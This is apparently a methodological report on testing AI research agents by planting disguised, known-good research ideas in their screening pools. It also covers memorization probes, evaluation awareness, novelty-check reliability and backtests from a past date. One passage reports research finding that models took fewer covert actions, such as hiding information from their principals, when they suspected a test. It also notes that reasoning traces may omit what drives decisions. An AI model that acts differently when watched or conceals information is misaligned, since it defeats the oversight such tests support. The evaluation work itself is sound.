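*Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (Peters and Ceci, 1982) describes a test of this kind on human reviewers. Peters and Ceci took one published article from each of 12 respected journals, all by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and submitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, and their reviewers could see authors' names.

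Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the work had already been published. They stopped three of the articles. The other nine went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers advised against publication, often citing "serious methodological flaws". In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary published with the study, Armstrong (1982) reports describing the plan to 22 professors who hadn't heard of it. On average, they predicted that the journals would detect 66% of the articles, compared with the 25% actually detected.

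The rejections are harder to interpret than the failure to notice. Peters and Ceci favoured reviewers' bias against unknown authors and institutions as the explanation. Armstrong agreed, but he also pointed out that the acceptance rate of one in nine (11%) was not significantly different from the journals' usual 20%. If every article had an independent 20% chance of acceptance whatever its quality, at least eight of the nine would be rejected about 44% of the time. The reviewers' decisions would then be largely a matter of luck, and the rejections would not be evidence that the invented names had any effect.

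Resubmitting another group of articles with equally prestigious names would have helped to separate the two explanations. Armstrong suggested repeating the study at journals that hide authors' names from reviewers. He also looked for signs of bias in the one acceptance and found that its supposed author had a common name and a real affiliation, the University of North Dakota. But another undetected article with the same affiliation was rejected, so this is weak evidence of bias.

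None of the reviewers' stated reasons for the eight rejections was that the article added nothing new, which counts against the objection that the field had moved on during the 18 to 32 months. The possibility that the second set of reviewers was right about the flaws is harder to dismiss. Publication was the only evidence that the articles were good, and journals that accept a fifth of what they receive accept some articles partly by luck. Armstrong also objected that nobody could check the work without the articles and the reviewers' reports. Peters told him that the researchers had promised confidentiality to get information from some of the journals.

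Peters and Ceci hid the authors well, but an odd institution may have given reviewers a reason to distrust the article. A disguise used to test a research agent could likewise add clues while removing others. Peters and Ceci's disguise would also be too light for a current language model, which was trained on far more papers than any journal reviewer has read and can sometimes recall a paper from its title alone.

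### Checking that the substance survives

Two specialists who know the original work check whether the disguised text keeps five parts of it: the hypothesis, the mechanism, the reason to expect a gain, the choice the method depends on, and the comparison that would show whether the idea works. In the distillation example, the light version keeps all five, while the heavy version keeps only the hypothesis and the comparison, both loosely stated.

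People who already know a method can easily fill in details that a vague description leaves out. A third specialist who doesn't know the source should therefore read only the disguised text and write half a page on how to implement the idea. If the first two specialists judge that this plan would test the original hypothesis, the disguised text has kept the substance of the idea. If the third specialist has to guess the main component, the rewriter adds the missing detail and repeats the check.

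Language models can help find missing points, but a person should make the final decision. For the experiment on limitations, Guo used one model to mark the passages to delete and a second to filter those choices. A manual check of four papers still removed four passages from the list, all from two of the papers.

The five raters who estimate how promising each idea was must also read the final disguised version. If four of them would run a pilot after reading the original plan but only one would after reading the disguised version, the idea belongs in the hard group or needs a better disguise. Under the earlier ratings, an agent that rejected the idea because the disguise described it poorly would be counted as failing to recognize an easy idea.

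### Asking the model whether it knows the idea

A recognition probe takes place in a fresh session, so that the question can't influence the agent's decision during the test. The model has no web access and is told to answer from memory. Guo used two probes. In the first, Guo gave the model a title, asked whether it had seen a paper with exactly that title, and asked for its guesses for the first author, venue, year, acceptance and awards. In the second, Guo told the model to try hard to remember, and asked for the authors and for specific findings that nobody could guess from the title, but allowed it to say that it didn't remember.

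Invented titles serve as controls that help a tester distinguish a model that remembers papers from one that claims to recognize every title. Guo tested 60 papers that ICLR had already decided on in 2026, split equally among talks, posters, rejections and withdrawals, along with 20 invented titles. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of the 60 papers and none of the invented titles. It named a first author for 27 papers, all correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 24 papers, named the first author of each correctly, and rejected every invented title. Twenty controls are too few to rule out occasional false claims, because a model that wrongly recognized 14% of invented titles would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 20.

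Opus 5.5 recognized 10 of the 15 papers presented as talks and 8 of the 15 presented as posters, but also 6 of the rejected papers and 4 of the withdrawn ones. A tester therefore has to check whether the model recognizes the comparison ideas as carefully as for the known-good ones.

Results for one model don't carry over to the next. Claude Opus 4.6, released about seven months before Opus 5.5, recognized one of the 60 titles. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognized none, and two Gemini 4 models recognized one and three. The models may differ in what they learned, in how readily they report recognizing a title, or in both. Testers need to repeat the probes whenever the agent's model changes, because a disguise that works on one model may fail on a later one.

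The tester should probe the model with the original title to check whether it recognizes the paper at all, and with the disguised text to check whether the disguise prevents that recognition. The controls for the second probe are invented ideas written in the same format.

| | Model recognizes the disguised text | Model doesn't recognize the disguised text |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the original title | The disguise has failed | The disguise seems to hold, but memory may still affect the judgement |
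| Model doesn't know the original title | It may know the method from later papers, so the disguise has failed | The best case |

The tester decides beforehand what counts as recognizing the idea. Correctly naming the title, an author, the method or a specific finding should count, but naming only the general field shouldn't. For example, "this is knowledge distillation" counts even if the model can't name an author. Answers can vary between attempts, so asking five times in separate sessions is safer than asking once. If any answer identifies the idea, the rewriter disguises the idea again or removes it from the set.

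### When a model says that it recognizes a paper

At the end of each review, Guo also asked the models whether they recognized the paper. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 both reviewed 39 of the decided ICLR papers. The separate probes had found no sign that Opus 4.6 knew any of these papers, but it answered yes for 11. It gave all 11 an accepting score, although the conference had rejected three and the researchers had withdrawn another. Based on the model's scores for papers with the same conference outcomes where it answered no, Guo estimated that about five of the 11 would get accepting scores.

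Memories that the probes missed could explain this by making the model more generous, but another result makes that doubtful. In 284 reviews of newer submissions, Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize 19 papers and gave 15 of them an accepting score. All 19 first appeared online three to nine months after the model's release, so it could not have seen them in training. It may have thought it recognized them because it found them convincing. The expected figure of five is also based on only four to eight papers for each conference outcome.

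Opus 5.5, by contrast, claimed recognition in 14 reviews of the decided papers and gave accepting scores to five, the number Guo's method predicted. At least in this small sample, a model can recognise a paper without judging it more favourably.

A tester should be cautious when a model only claims to recognize an idea, and give much more weight to a correct author or finding. Removing every idea that a model only claims to know could distort the test. With a model like Opus 4.6, this would remove mostly ideas that the model was about to accept, which would raise the measured miss rate. It is better to record these claims separately and report the miss rate with and without the affected ideas. The tester should also be cautious when a model doesn't recognize an idea, because it may have learned that a type of method works without being able to name any paper about it.

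### Telling planted ideas from the agent's own

The third check tests whether a simple classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups, can tell the planted ideas from those the agent wrote itself. The tester takes the 120 disguised texts and 120 of the agent's ideas on the same topics, trains the classifier on part of this collection, and uses it to sort the rest. The tester repeats this with different parts until there is a prediction for every text. Guessing would get about half of the 240 right and would exceed 56% only about one time in forty, so a higher score suggests that the disguise has left a pattern.

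The classifier should first use only features of style, such as sentence length, punctuation, headings and common words. If it can separate the groups, the tester can see which features differ and correct the template. A second run with the full text may find differences in subject or ambition. Some of these are unavoidable because the planted ideas came from elsewhere, but an agent that normally proposes small changes might notice 20 bold ideas arriving together.

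People may spot oddities that such a program misses. The tester can show each member of a panel one planted idea mixed with four of the agent's own and ask which one doesn't belong. Guessing gives the right answer 20% of the time. If ten people make 20 choices each, guessing would produce about 40 correct answers out of 200, while 80 would show that the disguise needs work. The panelists' explanations are often more useful than the score, since a remark such as "only this one names a risk in its last sentence" shows what to fix.

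A difference in style between known-good and comparison ideas would undermine the test more than one between planted ideas and the agent's own. The known-good and comparison ideas in the sample set come from different mixes of sources, which could affect their style, so the tester should run the style classifier on these two groups as well. If it can separate them by punctuation and sentence length alone, an agent could achieve a low miss rate and a low false-acceptance rate without judging the ideas. The tester should not give the classifier the full text for this comparison, because it may then separate the groups by correctly judging which ideas are good.

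### Recognizing an idea and suspecting a test

An agent may recognize an idea, suspect that it is being tested, or both. Recognizing an idea affects how the agent judges that idea, whereas suspecting a test can change how it treats the whole pool, for example by making it examine each proposal more carefully than usual. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use.

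*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, based on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for tests of research agents. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

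Suspecting a test can also change an agent's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that awareness of a test caused models to take fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the people they work for. That experiment was about honesty, so it doesn't show how suspicion would affect an agent's judgement of research ideas. The agent might accept fewer ideas because it expects hidden flaws, or more because it expects a hidden success.

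Recognition probes can't detect this problem, since a model that knows none of the ideas may still find the collection strange. To check for it, the tester gives a fresh session of the same model the agent's instructions and full pool, and asks how likely it is that the material comes from a test. The tester then asks the same question about pools without planted ideas. If the average answer is 60% with planted ideas and 30% without them, the planted ideas are making the model suspect a test. If both averages are about 30%, the planted ideas add no noticeable clue, although something else in the setup may still look artificial. The tester has to use a separate session because asking the question during the run would itself suggest a test.

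The tester can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests, benchmarks or planted material. Such a remark next to a particular idea is useful evidence that the agent suspected a test, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its decision.

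## Planting the ideas in a running agent's pool

Once the ideas are disguised and checked, the tester can add them to the pool that an agent is about to screen. No published study found as of October 2026 does this with disguised known-good ideas in a running agent. Liu and colleagues came closest with their novelty audit, but they ran the agents' checks outside the agents, on prepared proposals. Apart from a small pilot, they left open what happens inside an agent, which may respond to a rejection by writing a new proposal. Much of the design therefore has to be based on how existing agents store and screen ideas.

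### Four places to insert an idea

Agents often pass ideas from one stage to the next as text in a file. According to Liu and colleagues, the first AI Scientist stores each idea in such a file with a name, a title, an experiment description of two to four sentences and the agent's own ratings from 1 to 10. A tester can pause the agent between two stages and add an idea in the same format. Only the later stages can then reject it.

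| Where the idea enters | What the test covers | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the novelty check | Every stage, including the search for earlier work | The disguised proposal and a way to handle published ideas |
| Before the ranking | How the agent values the idea next to its own | The disguised proposal |
| Before the pilot experiment | Whether the agent implements the idea properly and interprets the result sensibly | The proposal and enough computing time |
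| Before the final selection | Whether the agent recognizes promising early results | The proposal, working code and real pilot results |

Planting ideas before the novelty check comes closest to the agent's ordinary use, but few of them may reach the late stages. If the novelty check and the ranking each keep half of 60 known-good ideas, only 15 get a pilot, and one extra failure changes the pilot's miss rate by almost seven percentage points. A tester who is mainly interested in the pilot should insert all 60 directly before it. The same ideas can be reused at several entry points if each run starts with a copy of the agent that has no memory of earlier runs.

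For the final selection, the tester should run the planted idea's pilot at the agent's usual scale and budget, because the polished results of a finished study would reveal which idea is the good one.

Some agents have further filters. An idea generator by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, which the audit also covers, drops any idea that closely resembles another in the same batch. This filter cut about 4,000 ideas to roughly 200. It could remove a planted idea because the agent had already written a similar one. The tester should count that as a wrongful rejection only if the surviving idea lacks the planted idea's mechanism.

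In other systems, a person makes the final choice. Someone picks which idea the second version of The AI Scientist will test, and Robin, another system in the audit's survey, ranks candidates for people to test in a laboratory. For these systems, the test covers only the list the agent hands over, and the tester records where each planted idea appears on it.

### How many ideas to plant and where they seem to come from

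An agent with a fixed budget can select a limited number of ideas, which limits how many known-good ones a tester can plant. Suppose an agent runs pilots on 10 of the 100 ideas in its pool. If 20 are planted known-good ideas, the agent has to reject at least 10 of them, so even perfect judgement would give a miss rate of 50%. If the tester instead plants three known-good ideas and their three matched comparison ideas, the agent can select all three good ones, and 94% of the pool is still the agent's own ideas. At six planted ideas per run, the sample set of 120 would take 20 runs.

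Even with few planted ideas, the agent may pass over a known-good one because ten of its own are better, and the only way to rule this out is to test those ten. The known-good idea and its matched comparison idea should go into the same run so that the tester can still check whether the agent ranked the known-good one higher. A few runs without planted ideas will also show whether planting changes how many of its own ideas the agent accepts.

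A planted idea should seem to come from the same source as the rest of the pool, so it should match the agent's writing style. If the file also records when the agent wrote each idea, which earlier idea it grew out of, or how highly the agent rated it, the planted idea needs believable entries for those too. The tester shouldn't invent the ratings, because they could influence the ranking. Instead, the agent's model can rate the planted ideas with the same prompt it uses for its own.

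The session history is harder to deal with, because an agent that wrote 94 ideas in one long session may notice that the other six never appeared in it. The tester can avoid this by starting the screening in a new session and presenting the whole pool, in random order, as "candidates collected earlier", which is true of every idea in it. In a separate experiment, the tester can check whether apparent origin affects the agent's decisions by attributing a random half of the agent's own ideas to a colleague. If the agent accepts 30% of the ideas under its own name and 20% of those under the colleague's, origin alone could produce a substantial part of a measured miss rate.

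### When the agent says an idea isn't new

An agent is right to reject an idea because it has already been published, however good the idea is. Testers can handle this by planting unpublished results, restricting what the agent can search, or scoring novelty rejections separately.

Unpublished results are the cleanest solution because the agent can keep using its normal search. But they are scarce, and another team may have published the same method in the meantime. A specialist should search the literature for each idea shortly before the test and remove any that have appeared.

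For published ideas, the tester can replace the agent's live search with a fixed collection of papers that ends before the idea first appeared. Removing only the original paper isn't enough, because later papers describe and cite the method. Liu and colleagues gave each novelty check up to 20 papers for each disguised copy of a published paper. With the original removed, none of the remaining papers contained the copy's idea, but CoI-Agent's check still rejected 31 of 380 copies and the check by Si, Yang and Hashimoto rejected 359. The originals appeared after the judging model's training data ended, so the rejections are unlikely to come from memory. The checks probably treated papers on neighbouring topics as if they contained the same idea. With older ideas, the model's memory of the original could cause more rejections, which a restricted search can't prevent.

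Searching a collection of 20 papers is also much easier than searching in real use. The test therefore shows how the agent compares an idea with the papers it is given, but provides little evidence about whether it would find the right papers among millions.

The last remedy is to leave the search unchanged and sort the rejections afterwards. A rejection is correct if the agent names a paper that contains the planted idea, and wrongful if it names a paper with a different method. Some rejections fit neither description, because a check can correctly reject an idea without finding the paper that contains it. When the originals were available, the check from the first AI Scientist named the original in 292 of its 380 rejections, even though it could name up to three papers. CoI-Agent's check named it in 362 of 368 rejections. If the agent names no suitable paper, the tester has to search for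 one before deciding whether the agent was wrong.

When an agent correctly rejects a planted idea as not novel, the tester doesn't learn whether the agent would have found it promising. To find out, the tester can insert the same idea before the ranking in a fresh run. Testers can reasonably use unpublished results to test the whole sequence and little-known published ideas to test the later stages, recording novelty rejections separately in both.

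### Good ideas with one familiar part

Many good ideas combine something new with something known, and a check that judges the whole proposal at once may reject it for the known part. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 ideas they had classified as novel. CoI-Agent's check kept 76 of the combined proposals, the first AI Scientist's kept 18, and the one by Si, Yang and Hashimoto kept none. Liu and colleagues' own check, ClaimNov, kept 91. It splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier papers, and a model then uses the results to decide on the whole proposal.

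The results were similar for real ICLR submissions in which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. The conference had accepted 62 of these papers. The first AI Scientist's check rejected 53% of the 62, CoI-Agent's 10% and ClaimNov 3%. The first AI Scientist's check rejected a smaller share, 40%, of the submissions that the conference had turned down. The auditors designed both ClaimNov and the tests on which it did well, so an independent comparison would be useful. Rejecting a planted idea counts as wrongful if the agent cites a paper that covers only one component and specialists agree that the rest is new.

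### How reliably language models judge novelty

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and other institutions measured how much a model's novelty verdicts depend on how someone asks for them. They began with 154 papers that ICLR had accepted for 2026. All were in the top tenth of their research area by average rating, most of their reviewers had praised their originality, and none had disputed it. The researchers compared these with two less novel groups: 145 rejected papers from the bottom tenth, whose reviewers had disputed their originality, and 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote when given only the name of a research area.

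A language model removed the experimental results from the human abstracts. Six GPT and Claude models then judged the ideas, either one at a time or in pairs. The models' training data ended before the submission deadline, so they are unlikely to have seen the papers and can't have seen the reviews.

For single ideas, the researchers used macro-F1, a score that combines accuracy on the novel ideas with accuracy on the others, with 100 meaning every verdict was right. With the standard prompt, the six models scored between 60.7 and 80.5 on the human ideas. These scores are modest, since the two groups came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings and should have been easier to tell apart.

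The wording of the question had a larger effect on pairs. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. In another, they asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. Leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs containing a generated idea by 52.6 points, to below 50% (ties counted as errors), and changed its verdict on 55.8% of those pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the same change shifted Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 points and GPT-5.4 by about 7.

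The researchers assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the human idea it was paired with. A computer science professor checked this assumption on 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were human, and chose the human idea as more novel every time. Those pairs included 25 on which Claude Opus 4.6 had disagreed with the assumption. One expert can't validate all the labels, but the instability of the verdicts doesn't depend on the labels, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

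Giving the models five abstracts of earlier papers improved some of them by up to 16 points and left others about the same. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the abstracts turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the model had called an idea novel because it combined two concepts. After reading abstracts of papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The audited checks made the same mistake on proposals with one familiar part.

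More elaborate systems did no better. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited searches scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 given five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. The AI Scientist's search loop and Idea Novelty Checker, a dedicated tool, both scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest plain prompt. Earlier evidence for Idea Novelty Checker was thin. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports 81% accuracy on 32 ideas. A separate study's 58 cases were all ideas already known not to be novel, as the survey points out, so a checker that rejected everything would have got them all right.

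A tester should use the agent's exact production prompt and run the novelty check several times on each planted idea. If the check rejects an idea in two of five runs, that counts as 0.4 of a rejection at that stage. With a single run, whether the idea counted as a miss would depend on chance.

### Ideas that the agent drops after a poor pilot

An agent can accept a proposal, start work on it and still abandon it for a bad reason. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observed this in two long experiments. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

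The agents had proposed some directions that these experts found impressive, but quickly dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterward. Lack of money doesn't explain this, because according to the researchers' own account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent and hours left before the deadline. When reviewing their own work, the agents had also identified many of the problems that the experts later found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

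A planted-idea test that ended at the written proposal would have recorded the abandoned directions as accepted. In the earlier invented example, an agent proposes to skip training images that a network already classifies confidently. If the agent tests this on a small artificial dataset in which every image is easy, the method skips almost everything and the network learns very little. The agent concludes that the idea doesn't work, although the idea appears to have done well in both the novelty check and the ranking.

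Chance can produce the same result even when the data are suitable. Suppose a good method improves accuracy by one percentage point, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If the agent runs the method and the baseline once each, the method will look no better than the baseline about 24% of the time. With five runs of each, this falls to about 6%.

When an agent drops a known-good idea after a pilot, specialists should check whether the code implemented the idea and whether the pilot could have detected the known gain. The tester can also run the original laboratory's code at the scale of the agent's pilot. If that run shows the gain but the agent's pilot didn't, the agent probably implemented the idea incorrectly. If that run doesn't show the gain either, the agent interpreted its result reasonably, but its pilots are too small to identify such ideas.

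The evidence from these two experiments is limited. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although a check with a second model and a different agent program reproduced the failures. Nobody tested the abandoned directions, and the study by Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings before execution predicted little about results. The experiments show that agents drop promising-looking ideas on weak evidence, but not how many of those ideas would have succeeded. Planting the successful approach from an unpublished paper would help to answer this, because its result is already known.

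### Recording rejections without knowing which ideas are planted

To find where an idea was rejected, the tester needs a record of every idea at every stage. The record should contain the idea's text as it entered the stage, the decision, any score and its cut-off, the papers the agent cited, and the agent's stated reason. For a pilot, it should also contain the code, the data, the number of runs and the computing time.

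| Recorded reason | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Already published | Whether the cited paper contains the whole idea |
| Duplicate of another idea in the pool | Whether the surviving idea keeps the mechanism |
| Unlikely to work or unimportant | How the raters judged the same text |
| Too vague or too expensive | Whether the disguise removed a detail, or the cost really exceeds the budget |
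| Pilot failed | Whether the code and data gave the idea a fair trial |
| Never selected | The idea's rank when the budget ran out |
| No reason given | How often the agent selects the idea when the tester repeats the choice |

An agent's stated reason for rejecting an idea can sound sensible even when the rejection is wrong. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compared language models with human judges of novelty and found that the models' reasoning closely resembled the humans' explanations, but the models' verdicts still differed significantly from the humans'. Specialists therefore have to judge whether each rejection was justified.

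The people who read these records shouldn't know which ideas are planted. A reader who knows that an idea succeeded may describe a weak pilot as unfair, or decide that a heavily revised version still counts as the same idea. The organiser can keep the list of planted ideas and give two readers a mixture of planted ideas and the agent's own, all labelled with random codes in the same format. The readers classify each outcome separately and then guess which ideas were planted. If their guesses are clearly better than chance, they may have recognised the planted ideas while classifying them. Anyone who chooses ideas as part of the system's normal operation also has to work without the list.

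After the run ends, the organiser has to remove the planted ideas and their results from the agent's memory, because agents such as DeepScientist use earlier findings to choose new ideas. The organiser also has to make sure that nobody publishes a planted laboratory result as the agent's own discovery.

### A real hypothesis among fifteen generated ones

Two published experiments hide a real hypothesis among false ones, but they give the model a prepared list instead of using a running agent. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that audited novelty) draws on 1,386 papers published since 2024 in 12 disciplines. A language model extracted each paper's research question, background, main hypothesis and "inspirations", the earlier findings that the hypothesis combined.

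For each paper, the researchers generated 15 decoy hypotheses. They made ten by giving a model only some of the real inspirations, and five by giving it false inspirations from other papers that models had ranked highly. A model then compared the real hypothesis with each decoy and chose the better one. Across 11 models, average accuracy ranged from 38% for Llama-3.1-70B to 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 50% for guessing.

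Many of the errors came from the order of the two texts. When the researchers swapped them, Llama-3.1-8B contradicted its first answer in 92% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 19%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a tester should still shuffle the pool and repeat any ranking that compares ideas side by side.

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used 1,323 of these papers to compare asking a model for its judgement with measuring how predictable the model finds each hypothesis. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For a hypothesis h with n tokens x, the main score is:

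S(h) = −(1/n) Σ_t log p(x_t | background, question, x_1 … x_(t−1))

A lower score means a more predictable text. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give a score of about 1.39. A second version of the score uses the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. With either version, the method picks the hypothesis with the lowest score, without prompting the model for an opinion.

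| Method | Real hypothesis in first place |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 6.3% |
| GPT-5, asked to name the five best of 16 | 16.6% |
| Raw-logit score, average of seven open models | 32.8% |
| Probability score, average of the same models | 33.1% |

The best single result was 53.1%, from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, with the raw-logit score. Rajwal and colleagues point out that they picked this figure afterwards as the highest of 14 combinations. They also tested only one prompted model with one prompt.

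They report that GPT-5 ranked the real hypothesis above a decoy in only 37.4% of comparisons, which they describe as worse than random. But GPT-5 named only five hypotheses per paper, and the calculation ranks the real one last whenever it isn't among them. If the unnamed hypotheses shared the remaining places evenly, the figure would be about 57%. GPT-5 also put the real hypothesis in its top five for 41.7% of papers, compared with 31% by guessing, so its judgement was weak but better than chance.

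The predictability scores may reflect the quality of the writing as much as the science, because the real hypotheses may be more fluent than the decoys, as Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge. A model with only a billion parameters succeeded, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Memorization is a less likely cause, because that model's training data ended in December 2023, before the papers appeared.

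The content of decoys can also make them too easy to reject. Ten of the 15 decoys in ResearchBench leave out part of what the real hypothesis combined, so a model might find the real one by choosing the most complete text. Nobody tested the decoys, so some could be good ideas that the scoring counts as false.

A tester who has to use generated decoys can check for clues in the wording by having a model score the hypotheses again without the background and research question. If the model still ranks the real hypothesis first in 30% of cases, the text alone contains clues to which one is real. Rewriting all the hypotheses in one style and with a similar amount of detail should reduce the problem, but real failed ideas are better for comparison than generated ones.

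The choice of comparison ideas can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent judges proposals only by how detailed they are. It might accept 54 of 60 detailed known-good ideas and only 3 of 60 vague decoys, for a miss rate of 10% and a false-acceptance rate of 5%. If the tester replaced the decoys with equally detailed ideas that had failed in the laboratory, the agent would accept about 54 of them too, and its false-acceptance rate would rise to about 90%.

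## Running a backtest from a past date

Planted-idea tests work best with unpublished results, which are scarce. A backtest can draw on published research instead, because the tester limits the agent to what people knew before the results came out. Suppose the agent runs on a language model whose training data end in June 2024. A backtest in October 2026 could go as follows:

1. The tester sets 1 July 2024 as the date the agent has to assume. The tester then gathers ideas that first became public in the following six months, without looking up what became of them.
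2. The tester collects the papers available on that date and closes the collection, so that the agent can't search anything else.
3. A writer states each idea as a researcher could have stated it on 1 July 2024.
4. The agent accepts or rejects each idea, and the organiser locks the verdicts before anyone consults later work.
5. Two assessors who haven't seen the verdicts find out what happened to each idea in the 18 months after it appeared. The organiser then compares their findings with the verdicts.

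Many ideas will have no clear outcome. Suppose 300 ideas include 40 with a reproduced gain, 70 with a clear failure and 190 with too little evidence. The 40 successes count toward the miss rate, the 70 failures count toward the false-acceptance rate, and the other 190 count toward neither. If there are too few successes, someone who takes no further part in the test can select ideas by outcome and match them as in the sample set.

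### Choosing the date

The date shouldn't be earlier than the end of the model's training data, since telling a model to ignore what it was trained on is not a dependable safeguard. *HindSight* uses June 2023 as its date and a model with training data up to December 2023, and mistakenly treats the six months between them as a safety margin. The model's training data could cover the first six months of the research it was supposed to anticipate.

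Journal and conference dates can also be too late, because a preprint may have appeared a year earlier. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUSP, a collection of 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The researchers dated the collection's journal papers by the earliest record they found in several databases of papers and preprints.

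Newer models leave fewer ideas to test because their training data extend to a later date. GPT-5.4's training data run to August 2025, and 4,577 of CUSP's 6,411 yes-or-no questions are about events before then.

### How long an idea gets to prove itself

Mao recommends waiting at least four years, because relevant papers can take that long to appear. Of the first ten questions in that study, fixed at the end of 2020, only five had relevant papers by the end of 2022. Eight had them by the end of 2024, and papers for the last two appeared in 2025. Nobody could study one of the questions, about detecting carbon dioxide on planets around the star TRAPPIST-1, until the James Webb Space Telescope was in operation.

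Experiments in machine learning are faster, so a shorter wait can be enough. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models predict which of four papers from the same conference would receive the most citations. For most models, they set the date at January 2025 and counted citations that November, leaving out one conference because its papers were too recent. Citations over such a short period probably reflect early visibility more than lasting value. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss work whose influence grows slowly and that a different time span might change the results.

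A tester can base the waiting time on older cases. Suppose other teams eventually reproduced 50 methods, 20 within one year, 36 within two and 46 within four. A two-year wait would leave 14 of these good ideas unconfirmed. The tester should label them unresolved, because calling an idea failed requires evidence that it failed. That avoids mislabeling them, but after a short wait the ideas with a confirmed result will mostly be ones that are quick to check. An agent that wrongly rejects slow, difficult ideas would look better on this set than it is.

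Every idea's outcome should be judged the same length of time after the idea first appeared. A longer wait gives more reliable outcomes but requires an older model. If a model's training data end in January 2026, nobody can run a four-year backtest on it before 2030.

### Freezing the earlier literature

Filtering a live search by publication date isn't enough. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, describes a search service restricted to material from before a chosen date. In an audit of 300 paper-search sessions, three returned content that was too new or that the auditors couldn't date. As another check, a model used the search results to forecast 150 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. With the restricted service, it did as well as the market price on the chosen date. With only a publication-date filter, it beat the market by 0.052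 on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. This advantage suggests that some pages with early dates contained later information.

Even the restricted service ranked papers slightly higher if they became prominent after the date. A tester can reduce this effect by ranking the frozen papers only by how closely their text matches the query.

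Citation counts also need to be frozen at the past date. Ye and colleagues gave models the citation counts of older papers as of October 2025, nine months after the date that most of the models had to assume. One of Mao's question generators used current counts to pick the most cited papers from before 2021, so its choices reflected which papers later researchers had found important. Mao notes that this bias favours the generator.

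The collection should contain complete papers where possible. In a trial on 600 pairs of ideas, Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 picked the better idea in 42.0% of pairs without search, 38.8% when it could read abstracts, and 53.0% when it received summaries of whole papers. The abstracts made the model favour older ideas, so an agent restricted to abstracts might reject new ideas that it would accept in normal use.

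### Writing the ideas and recording the verdicts

The best starting point is a text from the time, such as a grant plan, the first version of a preprint, or the list of open questions in a review article. Review articles provide few ideas. Mao found only 49 explicitly posed questions in 4,040 abstracts. The writer should cite a source from before the backtest date for each factual statement in an idea. Mao applies a similar rule to questions, using a program to reject any that rely on a later paper.

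A list of early sources doesn't remove all hindsight. The first draft of one of Mao's questions took for granted an earlier finding that the planet HD 209458 b had surprisingly little water vapour. An editor changed the question to ask whether the finding was real or an artefact of the analysis, and later papers concluded that it was an artefact. Mao published a log of such edits but acknowledges that the editors knew the later literature. In a test of supplied ideas, the writer should therefore work from a sheet that leaves out the outcomes, as in the disguising procedure.

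The agent receives the assumed date, the frozen collection and its normal screening prompt. For each idea, the tester records the decision, any score or rank, and the stated reason. Some runs will end without a decision. Ye and colleagues examined 1,759 agent runs and found that 504 used up their allowed steps before giving an answer, often because the agent kept repeating the same searches. It makes sense to count these runs as rejections, because in normal use the agent wouldn't pursue the idea, but the tester should decide this beforehand and report these runs separately.

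The organiser can lock the verdicts by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash doesn't reveal the verdicts, but it can be used later to prove that they are the original ones.

### Mao's backtest of astronomy questions

Mao's single-author preprint describes the most detailed published protocol of this kind. It divides papers on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system into a past collection and a future collection. In the first version, the past collection has 2,512 papers from 2015 to 2020 and the future collection has 1,891 from 2021 to 2026. A question generator may use only the past collection.

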